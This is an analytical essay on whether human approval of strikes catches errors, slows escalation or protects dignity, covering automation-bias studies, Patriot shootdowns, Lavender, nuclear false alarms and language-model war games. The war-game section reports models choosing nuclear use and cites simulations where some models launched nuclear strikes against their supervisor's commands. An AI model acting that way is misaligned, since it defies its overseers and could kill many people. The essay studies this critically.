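Researchers have mostly studied automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject software's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. Automation bias makes an approver less likely to catch a wrongful strike, while algorithm aversion leads her to refuse lawful ones.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to identify it. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether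 the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described this adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got advice, and did so more often when the adviser was described as well tested. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete novices distrust AI, that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and that greater knowledge corrects that overconfidence.

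These numbers are weaker evidence about approvers than they seem. The switching rate includes cases where the advice was good and changing the answer was sensible. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. They also answered before they saw the recommendation, whereas an approver usually sees the machine's proposal first and so may never form a view of her own.

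In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin analysed responses to good and bad advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets switched to the wrong answer when the algorithm's advice was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent of the public.

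The 92 per cent figure treats cadets as having followed bad advice only if they changed their answers. A cadet who was wrong at the start, and whom the bad advice confirmed, doesn't count as having followed it, so the figure is not the share of wrongful strikes that cadets would catch. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a little course credit and whose mistakes killed nobody. They were better at the task than the public, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent, although the statistical model adjusted for this. The result is still encouraging, because people who had some training and could check the advice mostly did not abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

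The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The paper describes these as trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but there were nearly as many of them as there were easy rounds with AI advice in total. Many of the supposed rejections may have been participants keeping answers that were already right.

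*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task and found far more deference. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot's opinion was random.

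In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, which had 423 participants, they reversed it 67.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong. Participants were somewhat less willing to change their minds when they had first identified civilians.

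Holbrook and his co-authors say that their task does not resemble real military targeting. The West Point cadets had a picture and a guide to check it against, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and never learned whether the robot had been right. The two groups also differed in other ways, including military training, so the contrast can't prove that the chance to check made the difference. It does fit what one would expect of a drone operator who sees a labelled box on a screen and has no other way to find out who is in the truck.

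The most realistic of these experiments is evidence against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a decision support system that a military had used for targeting. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), there was strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Features that explained the software's output reduced the aversion. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes what appears to be the same research. It reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and that more detailed information closed the gap. The article cautions against relying too much on one study.

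This counts against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests, but it doesn't show that they catch most wrongful strikes. A soldier who distrusts the program may refuse good proposals along with bad ones, much as the coin-tosser does. Explanations presumably closed the gap by making people readier to approve, which helps if the strike is lawful but does harm if the explanation is convincing and wrong. To find out how well approvers distinguish good proposals from bad, an experimenter needs proposals whose correct answers are known, and has to count both wrongful approvals and mistaken refusals.

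Two other studies looked at moral choices, where there may be no correct answer. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets playing drone operators weighed enemies against the risk to bystanders. They were influenced by advice from both an aggressive and a cautious AI, and reported feeling less responsible when working with either. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US cadets work for three months with a robot or a human adviser, then asked them to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. About 48 per cent changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and nearly all of those changed it again when it recommended protecting civilians. The robot and the human had almost the same effect.

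Every cadet in the Tossell study received advice, so some might have changed their minds anyway when asked a second time. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that approvers resist machines in particular. Replacing the program with a human analyst might leave the approver just as easy to sway.

Better software may also make approvers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an improved program reduces wrongful proposals from 100 to 20, but the share the approver catches falls from 50 to 10 per cent because she rarely sees a mistake. Wrongful strikes would fall from 50 to 18, but she would prevent only two, down from 50.

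### How Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened even though people were in charge of the missiles. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and, after the shootdowns, led the Army's efforts to make its operators more vigilant.

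The Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes the operator a supervisor rather than an approver. Crews used automatic mode because incoming ballistic missiles may leave too little time to authorise each launch.

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew had learned from their training and commanders that the system was reliable, and they fired. Hawley thinks they did what the Army had taught them. Horowitz and Kahn note that the equipment meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones also failed.

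Commanders then wanted a second look before anything fired, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No missile could launch until somebody made a launcher ready, which came close to an approval rule.

The F-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer overseeing engagements from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, and he either didn't know this or forgot it in the rush. As soon as a launcher became ready, it fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18 instead.

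An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board later concluded there had been enough evidence to do so, but Hawley attributes that finding to hindsight. He doubts that the crew even knew they had engaged an aircraft.

The second look failed because the director didn't understand what his order would do. Commanders had added a human step without making it a decision about whether to fire. His information about the supposed missile also came from the system that had falsely detected it. A separate source might have shown him that there was no missile.

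Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, and a specialist on the later investigation told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. But after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot first engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Crews practised set drills, which did little to prepare them for a false track. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the official policy on human control.

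The Patriot's design also made its operators' job harder. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2025) argues that the US military's way of buying software leaves too little room for operators' advice until late in development, when changes are expensive. He quotes Hawley on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, after spending so much on it.

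The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded to the second shootdown with a much stricter approval rule. It forbade batteries to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers authorised the engagement. Patriot batteries did not fire again in that campaign, and so hit no more friendly aircraft. But Hawley points out that batteries often have too little time to get such permission before a ballistic missile arrives. The delay did no harm in this case only because no more enemy missiles came.

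The Army later added oversight and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not rehearsed. The two shootdowns don't show how often the crews caught bad engagements, because we don't know how many they stopped.

People can also reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule that allows a person only to refuse a launch, not start one, would prevent this kind of mistake, provided the software did not propose the launch.

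### The dispute over Lavender

The most serious allegation from recent fighting that human approval was only nominal concerns Lavender, an Israeli program used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. By their accounts, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though an internal check of a sample had found about 10 per cent of the identifications wrong.

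If those figures are right, the review could hardly have caught many errors. An officer spending 20 seconds on each name could clear 180 an hour. Checking that the target was male would reveal that a woman had been listed by mistake, but not that a male civilian had. If the sample was representative, 10 per cent of the 37,000 people listed, or 3,700, were there by mistake, though Israel did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

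The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Kahn and her co-authors also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, the strikes may still have been unlawful, but the important decision came earlier, when somebody chose how sure the military had to be before treating a man as a target. An analyst could then review each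 file carefully and still approve people whom a stricter threshold would have spared.

These accounts conflict on how long the review took, what the analysts checked and what a place on the list meant. The military could settle some of this by letting an independent body examine the logs, which might show how many names analysts rejected, how long they took and what else they consulted. Until then, Lavender is evidence that approval might have been nominal on a very large scale, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how often approvers catch wrongful strikes. Neither can the experiment with Israeli personnel, because people may behave differently in a study than in the first weeks of a war, when commanders are demanding targets.

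### Why good refusals are hard to find

A wrongful strike leaves bodies, wreckage and sometimes an inquiry. But if a drone operator refuses to attack a pickup truck, it drives away, and she may never learn whether the driver was a farmer. Her refusal can be counted as a catch only if someone later identifies the driver, and an army has little reason to investigate a strike that never happened.

Even when a refusal is recorded, the reason may not be. The same entry, "not engaged", might cover an approver's doubts, bad weather, a lost signal or a shortage of missiles. Targeting records are also usually secret. And an analyst who rejects a weak file early may keep it from becoming a formal proposal, so her refusal is never counted.

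Little evidence survives about averted strikes. Hawley, for example, cites anecdotal reports from the 1991 war of "close calls" in which Patriot's automatic mode nearly led to attacks on friendly aircraft, but he doesn't say what prevented them. Alert operators may have stepped in, or the crews may have been lucky. The best-known refusal in a related field is a Soviet officer's decision in 1983 to treat a missile warning as a false alarm. It became famous because of what might have followed had he treated the warning as real, and he was not approving a strike on a particular target.

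The known cases make approvers look worse than they are, since failures come to light more easily than successes. Nobody can work out how much worse from accidents alone. Armed forces could get a better estimate by planting strike proposals with known answers in realistic exercises, including proposals to strike civilian vehicles that the software has labelled as military. Airport security agencies test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Armed forces could then count how many wrongful proposals approvers refuse and how many lawful ones they refuse by mistake, two numbers missing from most of the experiments.

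Exercises can overstate how often approvers catch wrongful strikes, because people who know they are being tested pay closer attention. For a realistic test, the planted proposals would have to be rare and hard to spot, and the approvers would need to be as tired and busy as they are in war.

### When a veto is likely to work

An approver has the best chance of catching an error if she has information that the software lacks. A second camera, a report from soldiers nearby or a list of vehicles that aid agencies have registered could expose a mistaken label. The West Point cadets could compare the algorithm's answer with the aircraft itself, but the Patriot director depended on the track that the system had created. Even so, several sources can mislead an approver at once, as Ramos's did in Afghanistan.

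She also needs enough time for each decision. In an eight-hour shift with no breaks, she has 12 minutes for each proposal if a program sends her 40, but only 72 seconds if it sends 400. The pressure is likely to grow as armies use software to save staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that a US Army corps using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Some of the people no longer involved might have noticed a mistake. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, the US military reportedly used Maven to bring targets to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days.

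Approvers may also catch more wrongful strikes if they examine the evidence and record their own view before seeing the program's recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing delays of this kind because a similar method reduced overreliance on AI in a study of meal planning. Meal planning is very different from approving strikes, but the method would be easy to try in a military exercise.

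Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who tried to control each interception would be overwhelmed. Requiring human approval in that setting would stop few errors and might let missiles through. By contrast, an approver can usually wait for more information before a planned strike on a building that has stood in the same place for months.

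## Whether approval slows escalation

An approver who never spotted an error could still do some good by being slow. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drones, and each side's drones automatically return fire. If every reply takes five seconds, the drones can trade a dozen shots in the first minute, before either defence minister has had time to intervene. Suppose instead that one country requires an officer to approve each shot, and she takes ten minutes. The shooting stops while she decides, as long as the other side's drones only return fire. She also has time to consider whether there was an attack at all, since the software might have misclassified a collision or a false radar track as one.

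Her ten-minute delay applies to the single shot she decides on. Restraint between the two countries depends on her government, which decides whether to retaliate, send more ships or apologise. The delay gives ministers a chance to stop the fighting if they hear about it in time and want it to stop, but it only postpones a war they want.

Whether approval slows escalation also depends heavily on how long a government thinks it can wait. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the "sidestepping of human firebreaks" among the risks of bringing AI into nuclear affairs, but argues that stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack. A leader who is sure her weapons would survive can wait to find out whether a warning is real, but if she expects to lose them within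 half an hour, she has a reason to hurry her officers.

### Petrov and the American false alarms

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer most often credited with stopping a nuclear war, had no power to approve or refuse a launch. In September 1983 he commanded a bunker south of Moscow that checked Soviet satellite warnings before passing them to the main early-warning centre. The satellites had joined the warning system that year, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). They were meant to give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes' notice of an attack, compared with at most 15 from ground radars. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, an alarm sounded and the system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol's best guess is that sunlight had glinted off high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

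Petrov believed that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles, so he judged the alarm false. By the usual account, he told his superiors so, though the General Staff may have received the warnings automatically anyway. Several more command posts stood between Petrov and any decision to launch, and specialists disagree about how Soviet leaders would have responded if he had confirmed the warning. Some think the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating.

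So the evidence doesn't establish that Petrov prevented a war. His case does show that a person can reject a machine's warning by checking something the software did not, such as whether a real attack would look like the one reported. We can't infer from one case how often officers do that, or how often they dismiss a real warning. The case is also a poor test of an approval rule, because without Petrov the warning would have gone to other officers rather than launching missiles automatically.

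Forden and colleagues write that Petrov believed the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat, because blaming human error spared them from admitting that the system had gone into service too early and with flaws. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reports that his superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. Petrov himself is the main source for the investigators' motive. If he was right, a correct decision does not protect an officer when it embarrasses the people responsible for the system.

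American officers had faced similar alarms three years earlier, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what they did. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. At 2.28 NORAD, the command that analysed data from all the warning sensors, gave the all-clear because no sensor had detected anything. Yet at 2.39 the Pentagon's command centre convened an emergency conference, and at 2.49 it raised the conference to a level that included more senior officers. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later. The conference ended at 2.57. The cause was a 47-cent computer chip that inserted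 stray 2s into a message reporting the number of incoming missiles. On 6 June the same fault sent the bomber crews back to their aircraft.

The officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, but they kept following the procedures that the false display had triggered. The reconstruction concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything" and suggests that the checklist might have worked better with an option for officers who didn't trust the display. Still, nobody fired, partly because the early steps were reversible. Bomber crews can start their engines and shut them down again, so Strategic Air Command could prepare for an attack without committing anyone to a response. Doubting a warning is less risky for an officer when the next step on her list can be undone.

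### War games with people and with language models

Since real crises are rare, researchers have also studied escalation in war games. The game closest to the strait example appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by RAND, a US research organisation that advises the armed forces. The players acted out a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and Japan all had large numbers of autonomous systems.

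An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, describes the game move by move. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, and the American players saw no point in it. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

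RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. It also found that escalation was less likely for a side that left decisions mainly to people and put mainly machines in harm's way, as the Americans and Japanese did. But their caution lost them the initiative to China.

This is some support for approval rules, but China both relied more on machines to decide and had more people in harm's way, and one exploratory game can't separate the effects of the two. The Chinese players might have retaliated just as hard for the submarine's crew if human officers had made every earlier decision. And the side that chose to sink the submarine was the one with people in charge.

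Since then, many researchers have replaced the players with language models, the software behind chatbots, which act as national leaders or advise them. A model playing a president does not represent a weapon that needs approval to fire, and a game between two models has no approver whose effect researchers could measure. These studies are relevant to approval mainly because they suggest what advice a leader might get from a decision support system, and how bad the results could be if she followed it unchecked.

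The study that started this line of research used models that are now outdated. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how each country chose daily from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, in no predictable pattern, but violent and nuclear actions were rare and peaceful ones were more common. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback.

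Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose their moves privately and at the same time. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 and 86 per cent of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a token one to complete surrender.

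Payne found that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The time limit set a turn on which the losing side would lose for good, which gave that side a reason to gamble, but it did not give the models less time to think. The result therefore does not show that haste causes escalation, or that approval would prevent it by slowing things down. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. An approver who takes an extra ten minutes would not remove a deadline of this kind and might bring it closer.

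The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen move with a harsher one to imitate an accident or an unauthorised attack, and only the side whose move was changed knew it was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from these replacements, although it had already chosen extreme moves. Required human approval could help most in such cases, because it gives the side that had the accident time to explain before the other side responds. This is conjecture, since Payne's games didn't include human approval.

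The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), reported much lower numbers. It put 151 scenarios written by specialists to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, mostly threats. No model recommended actual use more than 1.9 per cent of the time. When a model was asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, it gave the same answer throughout on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. A minister who consulted such a program once might act on advice that she would not have got a minute later, which is a good argument for making someone stop and ask again.

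The design of a game may affect escalation as much as the model does. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis in which models kept finding ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and say they cannot tell whether their results differ from Payne's because of the goal or because the models could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. An earlier essay in War on the Rocks warned that games like Payne's reveal more about language models than about crises between humans.

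People do not reliably show more restraint than machines. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts and a set of language models played the same US–China crisis, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), however, the human team threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations and escorted shipping through the strait, while the AI's advice was more defensive. The crew of the *Vincennes* likewise overrode a correct identification under stress. Requiring a person's consent can slow a machine down, but it won't restrain anybody if that person is the one pressing for action.

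*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes 2025 simulations in which some of 12 newer models launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands. Telling software to wait for approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than building a weapon that cannot fire until approval arrives.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US campaign against Iran in 2026 is evidence that approval and speed can coexist. In the first day of the campaign, which began on 28 February, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, according to military statements collected in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the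 opening assault on Iraq in 2003. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total by 28 March at more than 11,000, or about 380 a day.

Those are the military's own counts, and other campaigns have matched them. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, calculates from Israeli announcements that Israel hit about 478 targets a day in the first weeks of the Gaza war. Israel also claimed to have hit 1,600 targets in Lebanon in 24 hours in September 2024.

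Officials say that people stayed in charge of targeting in Iran. Cooper said on 11 March that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. A Central Command spokesman said that AI did the initial screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on verification, according to a Bloomberg report that Jewish World Review reprinted. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. Usually, according to the same article, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, specialists match weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.

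The public statements do not show whether the approvers had real control, because they omit how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target and how many strikes they refused. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports only that officers "supposedly" review every target, and cites analysts who worry that the time for review is shrinking. At least one serious error got through. On the first day, a US missile apparently hit a girls' school in Minab. Military investigators have blamed outdated coordinates, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

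A thousand strikes in a day is compatible with careful review. If each review takes 30 minutes, a thousand reviews take 500 hours, which 63 officers could finish in one eight-hour shift. Many of the targets were also fixed sites that staff could have reviewed before the war began. But this also means that approval need not slow a campaign. Although each strike waits half an hour for review, officers can review many targets at once, so the campaign's pace depends on how many reviewers and weapons commanders can find.

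Those reviewers also had no say over escalation. They could ask whether a building was a missile depot, but the president had already decided to go to war. A reviewer who thought the war was a mistake had no grounds for rejecting a lawful target.

### When there is time to wait

Waiting for approval is most dangerous in last-second defence. An anti-tank rocket fired from 300 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in one second, so armies let protective systems on vehicles shoot it down automatically. The ICRC notes that armed forces typically have a person supervise these systems and the similar guns on warships. Requiring approval for each shot could get people killed and also make escalation more likely. If a ship sinks with 200 sailors aboard because an officer was still deciding whether to fire, its government will face far more pressure to retaliate than if the gun had destroyed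 the missile. The Patriot shootdowns show that automatic fire can also hit the wrong target, so commanders have good reason to turn it on only when they expect an attack.

Retaliation is the opposite case. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note. A government whose forces would survive an attack loses little by waiting a few extra minutes, which may bring a second sensor's reading or a call from the other capital. The same holds on a smaller scale for a first strike across a border or an attack on another country's command posts. But the delay can restrain anyone only if the request reaches a person who can weigh the political consequences, because a lieutenant who checks only whether the target is military will approve the strike ten minutes later.

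The drones in the strait are an intermediate case. Because they carry no crew, the country that requires approval can have them retreat automatically while the officer decides, and accept that it will sometimes lose one. It would also have to tell her beforehand that nobody will punish her for a lost drone, because an officer who expects blame for waiting has a strong reason to approve the shot quickly.

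## Whether a human decision protects the dignity of those killed

Some lawyers and philosophers would require a human decision even if machines never struck the wrong target. They think dignity requires that a person weigh a life before taking it. Suppose an approver is watching an enemy colonel drive along an empty road with nobody else nearby. She knows who he is, and his death will not widen the war. When the software proposes a strike, she thinks for several minutes and then approves it. She has caught no error and slowed no escalation, but they would still say her decision mattered because she weighed the colonel's life.

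### The argument in steps

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, put the argument to governments in a 2013 report. He supposed that autonomous weapons could obey IHL and would save lives overall, and asked whether letting them decide whom to kill would still be wrong in itself. If so, he wrote, nothing else could justify using them, however well they performed. His reasoning comes to roughly this:

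1. Killing a person, even lawfully, requires the killer to recognise what he is taking and to accept responsibility for it.
2. Only a being capable of moral judgement can do that.
3. A machine is not capable of moral judgement.
4. Therefore a person must decide on each killing.

Heyns wrote that a human being has to "internalize" the cost of each life lost. He pointed out that people let machines act as line judges in sport but not as judges in court, and that legal systems are reluctant even to try a defendant in his absence. In his later papers, he wrote about dignity. In a 2016 passage that Heller quotes, he said that letting a machine choose may amount to treating a person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". He was most forceful about policing, where he called using unmanned systems to deliver force an affront to human dignity. Some states have since adopted that reasoning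 in the Geneva talks, according to the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018).

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from the rights to life and due process. He describes due process as the right to question a rule and the way officials apply it, and to appeal to human understanding. He thinks a court that let a program convict people would violate that right, however accurate the program was. He wants the same protection for anyone an army might kill, through an informed and considered human decision in every use of force. He adds that international humanitarian law already presupposes human judgement. For example, to decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, a soldier must judge how much harm the civilian's act would do, how directly it would cause that harm, and whether the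 civilian means it to help one side against the other.

The comparison with a court fits that civilian better than it fits the colonel. IHL lets an army kill enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, even while they sleep far behind the front, and the army does not have to show that a particular soldier has done anything wrong. Asaro is therefore asking for more than IHL gives combatants.

The last step of the argument is also open to doubt. Heller replies that an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people chose, so a person has already decided to kill. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, call such observations true but incomplete, because engineers train these systems as well as program them, and the systems then pick out targets by statistical inference. A simpler answer is that a commander who switches on a drone at dusk may fully accept that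 people will die, but she can't recognise what she is taking from any one of them because she doesn't know who they will be. How much that matters depends on what dignity requires, and writers on the subject use the word in at least three senses.

### Consideration, mercy and conscience

On one version of the argument, the killer owes the victim consideration. Someone capable of moral judgement must think about the victim before killing him, even if he never knows it. Heyns wanted a human being to "decide afresh" each time, and Human Rights Watch similarly objects to algorithms that reduce people to data points.

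A different version of the argument is about mercy, and holds that the victim must have someone he could appeal to. In a 2017 paper that Renic and Schwarz quote, Heyns complained that people facing a machine have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". As "futile or not" implies, the appeal may fail on this version, as long as somebody could have answered it. The 2013 report makes the related point that soldiers sometimes show more compassion than the law demands, whereas a machine built to meet the legal minimum will never exceed it.

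The version based on *conscience* concerns the killer, who must exercise moral judgement in taking a life and then live with having taken it. Heyns thought this restrains whole societies. He noted that the leaders who had personally taken the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations. But those leaders had directed entire wars, so their example is weak evidence about an operator who answers prompts.

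A decision can satisfy one version of the dignity argument and fail another. A general who lies awake before ordering a barrage on hundreds of men he will never see has a working conscience, but he has not considered any of them individually. An analyst who studies one man's file all day and approves a strike for the following week has considered him individually, but the man has no way to tell her if he changes his mind about the war before the strike.

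### Artillery, bombing and cruelty

Amanda Sharkey (2018) opposes relying on dignity alone because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons and technologies compromise it too. She recommends that opponents of autonomous weapons combine several kinds of objection. Separating the three versions removes some of the ambiguity, since each makes sense without the word "dignity". But if a government writes "dignity" into a rule without defining it, its officers will still have to guess whether it means a minute's thought or the freedom to show mercy.

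The comparison with older weapons is more damaging to the dignity argument. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Heller quotes, observed that every feature of autonomous weapons that seems to offend dignity might also be present in conventional acts of war. Heller points out that the crew of a B-52 bombing from 25,000 feet know nothing about the individuals below, and that infantry fire barrages to fill an area without aiming at anyone in particular. Heller also cites the Mark 46, a homing torpedo dropped from helicopters since the 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within its range. If killing people without considering them individually violates their dignity, armies have been violating it for generations with little protest on that ground.

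One could accept this and also condemn bombing and artillery barrages, since armies have long done many things that are wrong. But on that view, a state that gave up autonomous drones and went back to howitzers would do no more to protect the dignity of those it killed, and it might kill more people.

Heyns's wording suggests a better reply. He objected that delegating the decision rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". A gunner shelling a tree line ten miles away can't find out who is standing there, but a drone hovering above one man can show him to an operator. If the army could have someone consider him and chooses not to, it slights him in a way that the gunner doesn't slight whoever is in the trees. So the more precisely a weapon can pick out individuals, the stronger the case for having a person consider them. An army could reasonably require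 approval for an anti-personnel drone but not for a mortar.

This reply makes dignity one consideration among several rather than the overriding one that Heyns took it to be, because what is feasible depends on time, staff and danger. The reply also counts against some strikes that people carried out. In what Heller calls signature strikes, American drone crews attacked groups of men whose behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing who they were. The crews had cameras and often had time, so these strikes cannot be defended on the ground that humans piloted the drones.

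Heller's other main objection is that human killers are often cruel or indifferent. Soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive and rarely reflect on the value of the lives they take. He cites a drone pilot who compared remote combat to a video game. It is also not obvious that victims would prefer a human killer. Heller borrows an idea from the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, that a man who begs for his life and is refused suffers an anguish no machine could cause him. A machine also wouldn't kill him out of hatred for his religion. A man killed by a missile fired from miles away cannot know whether a person or a program launched it.

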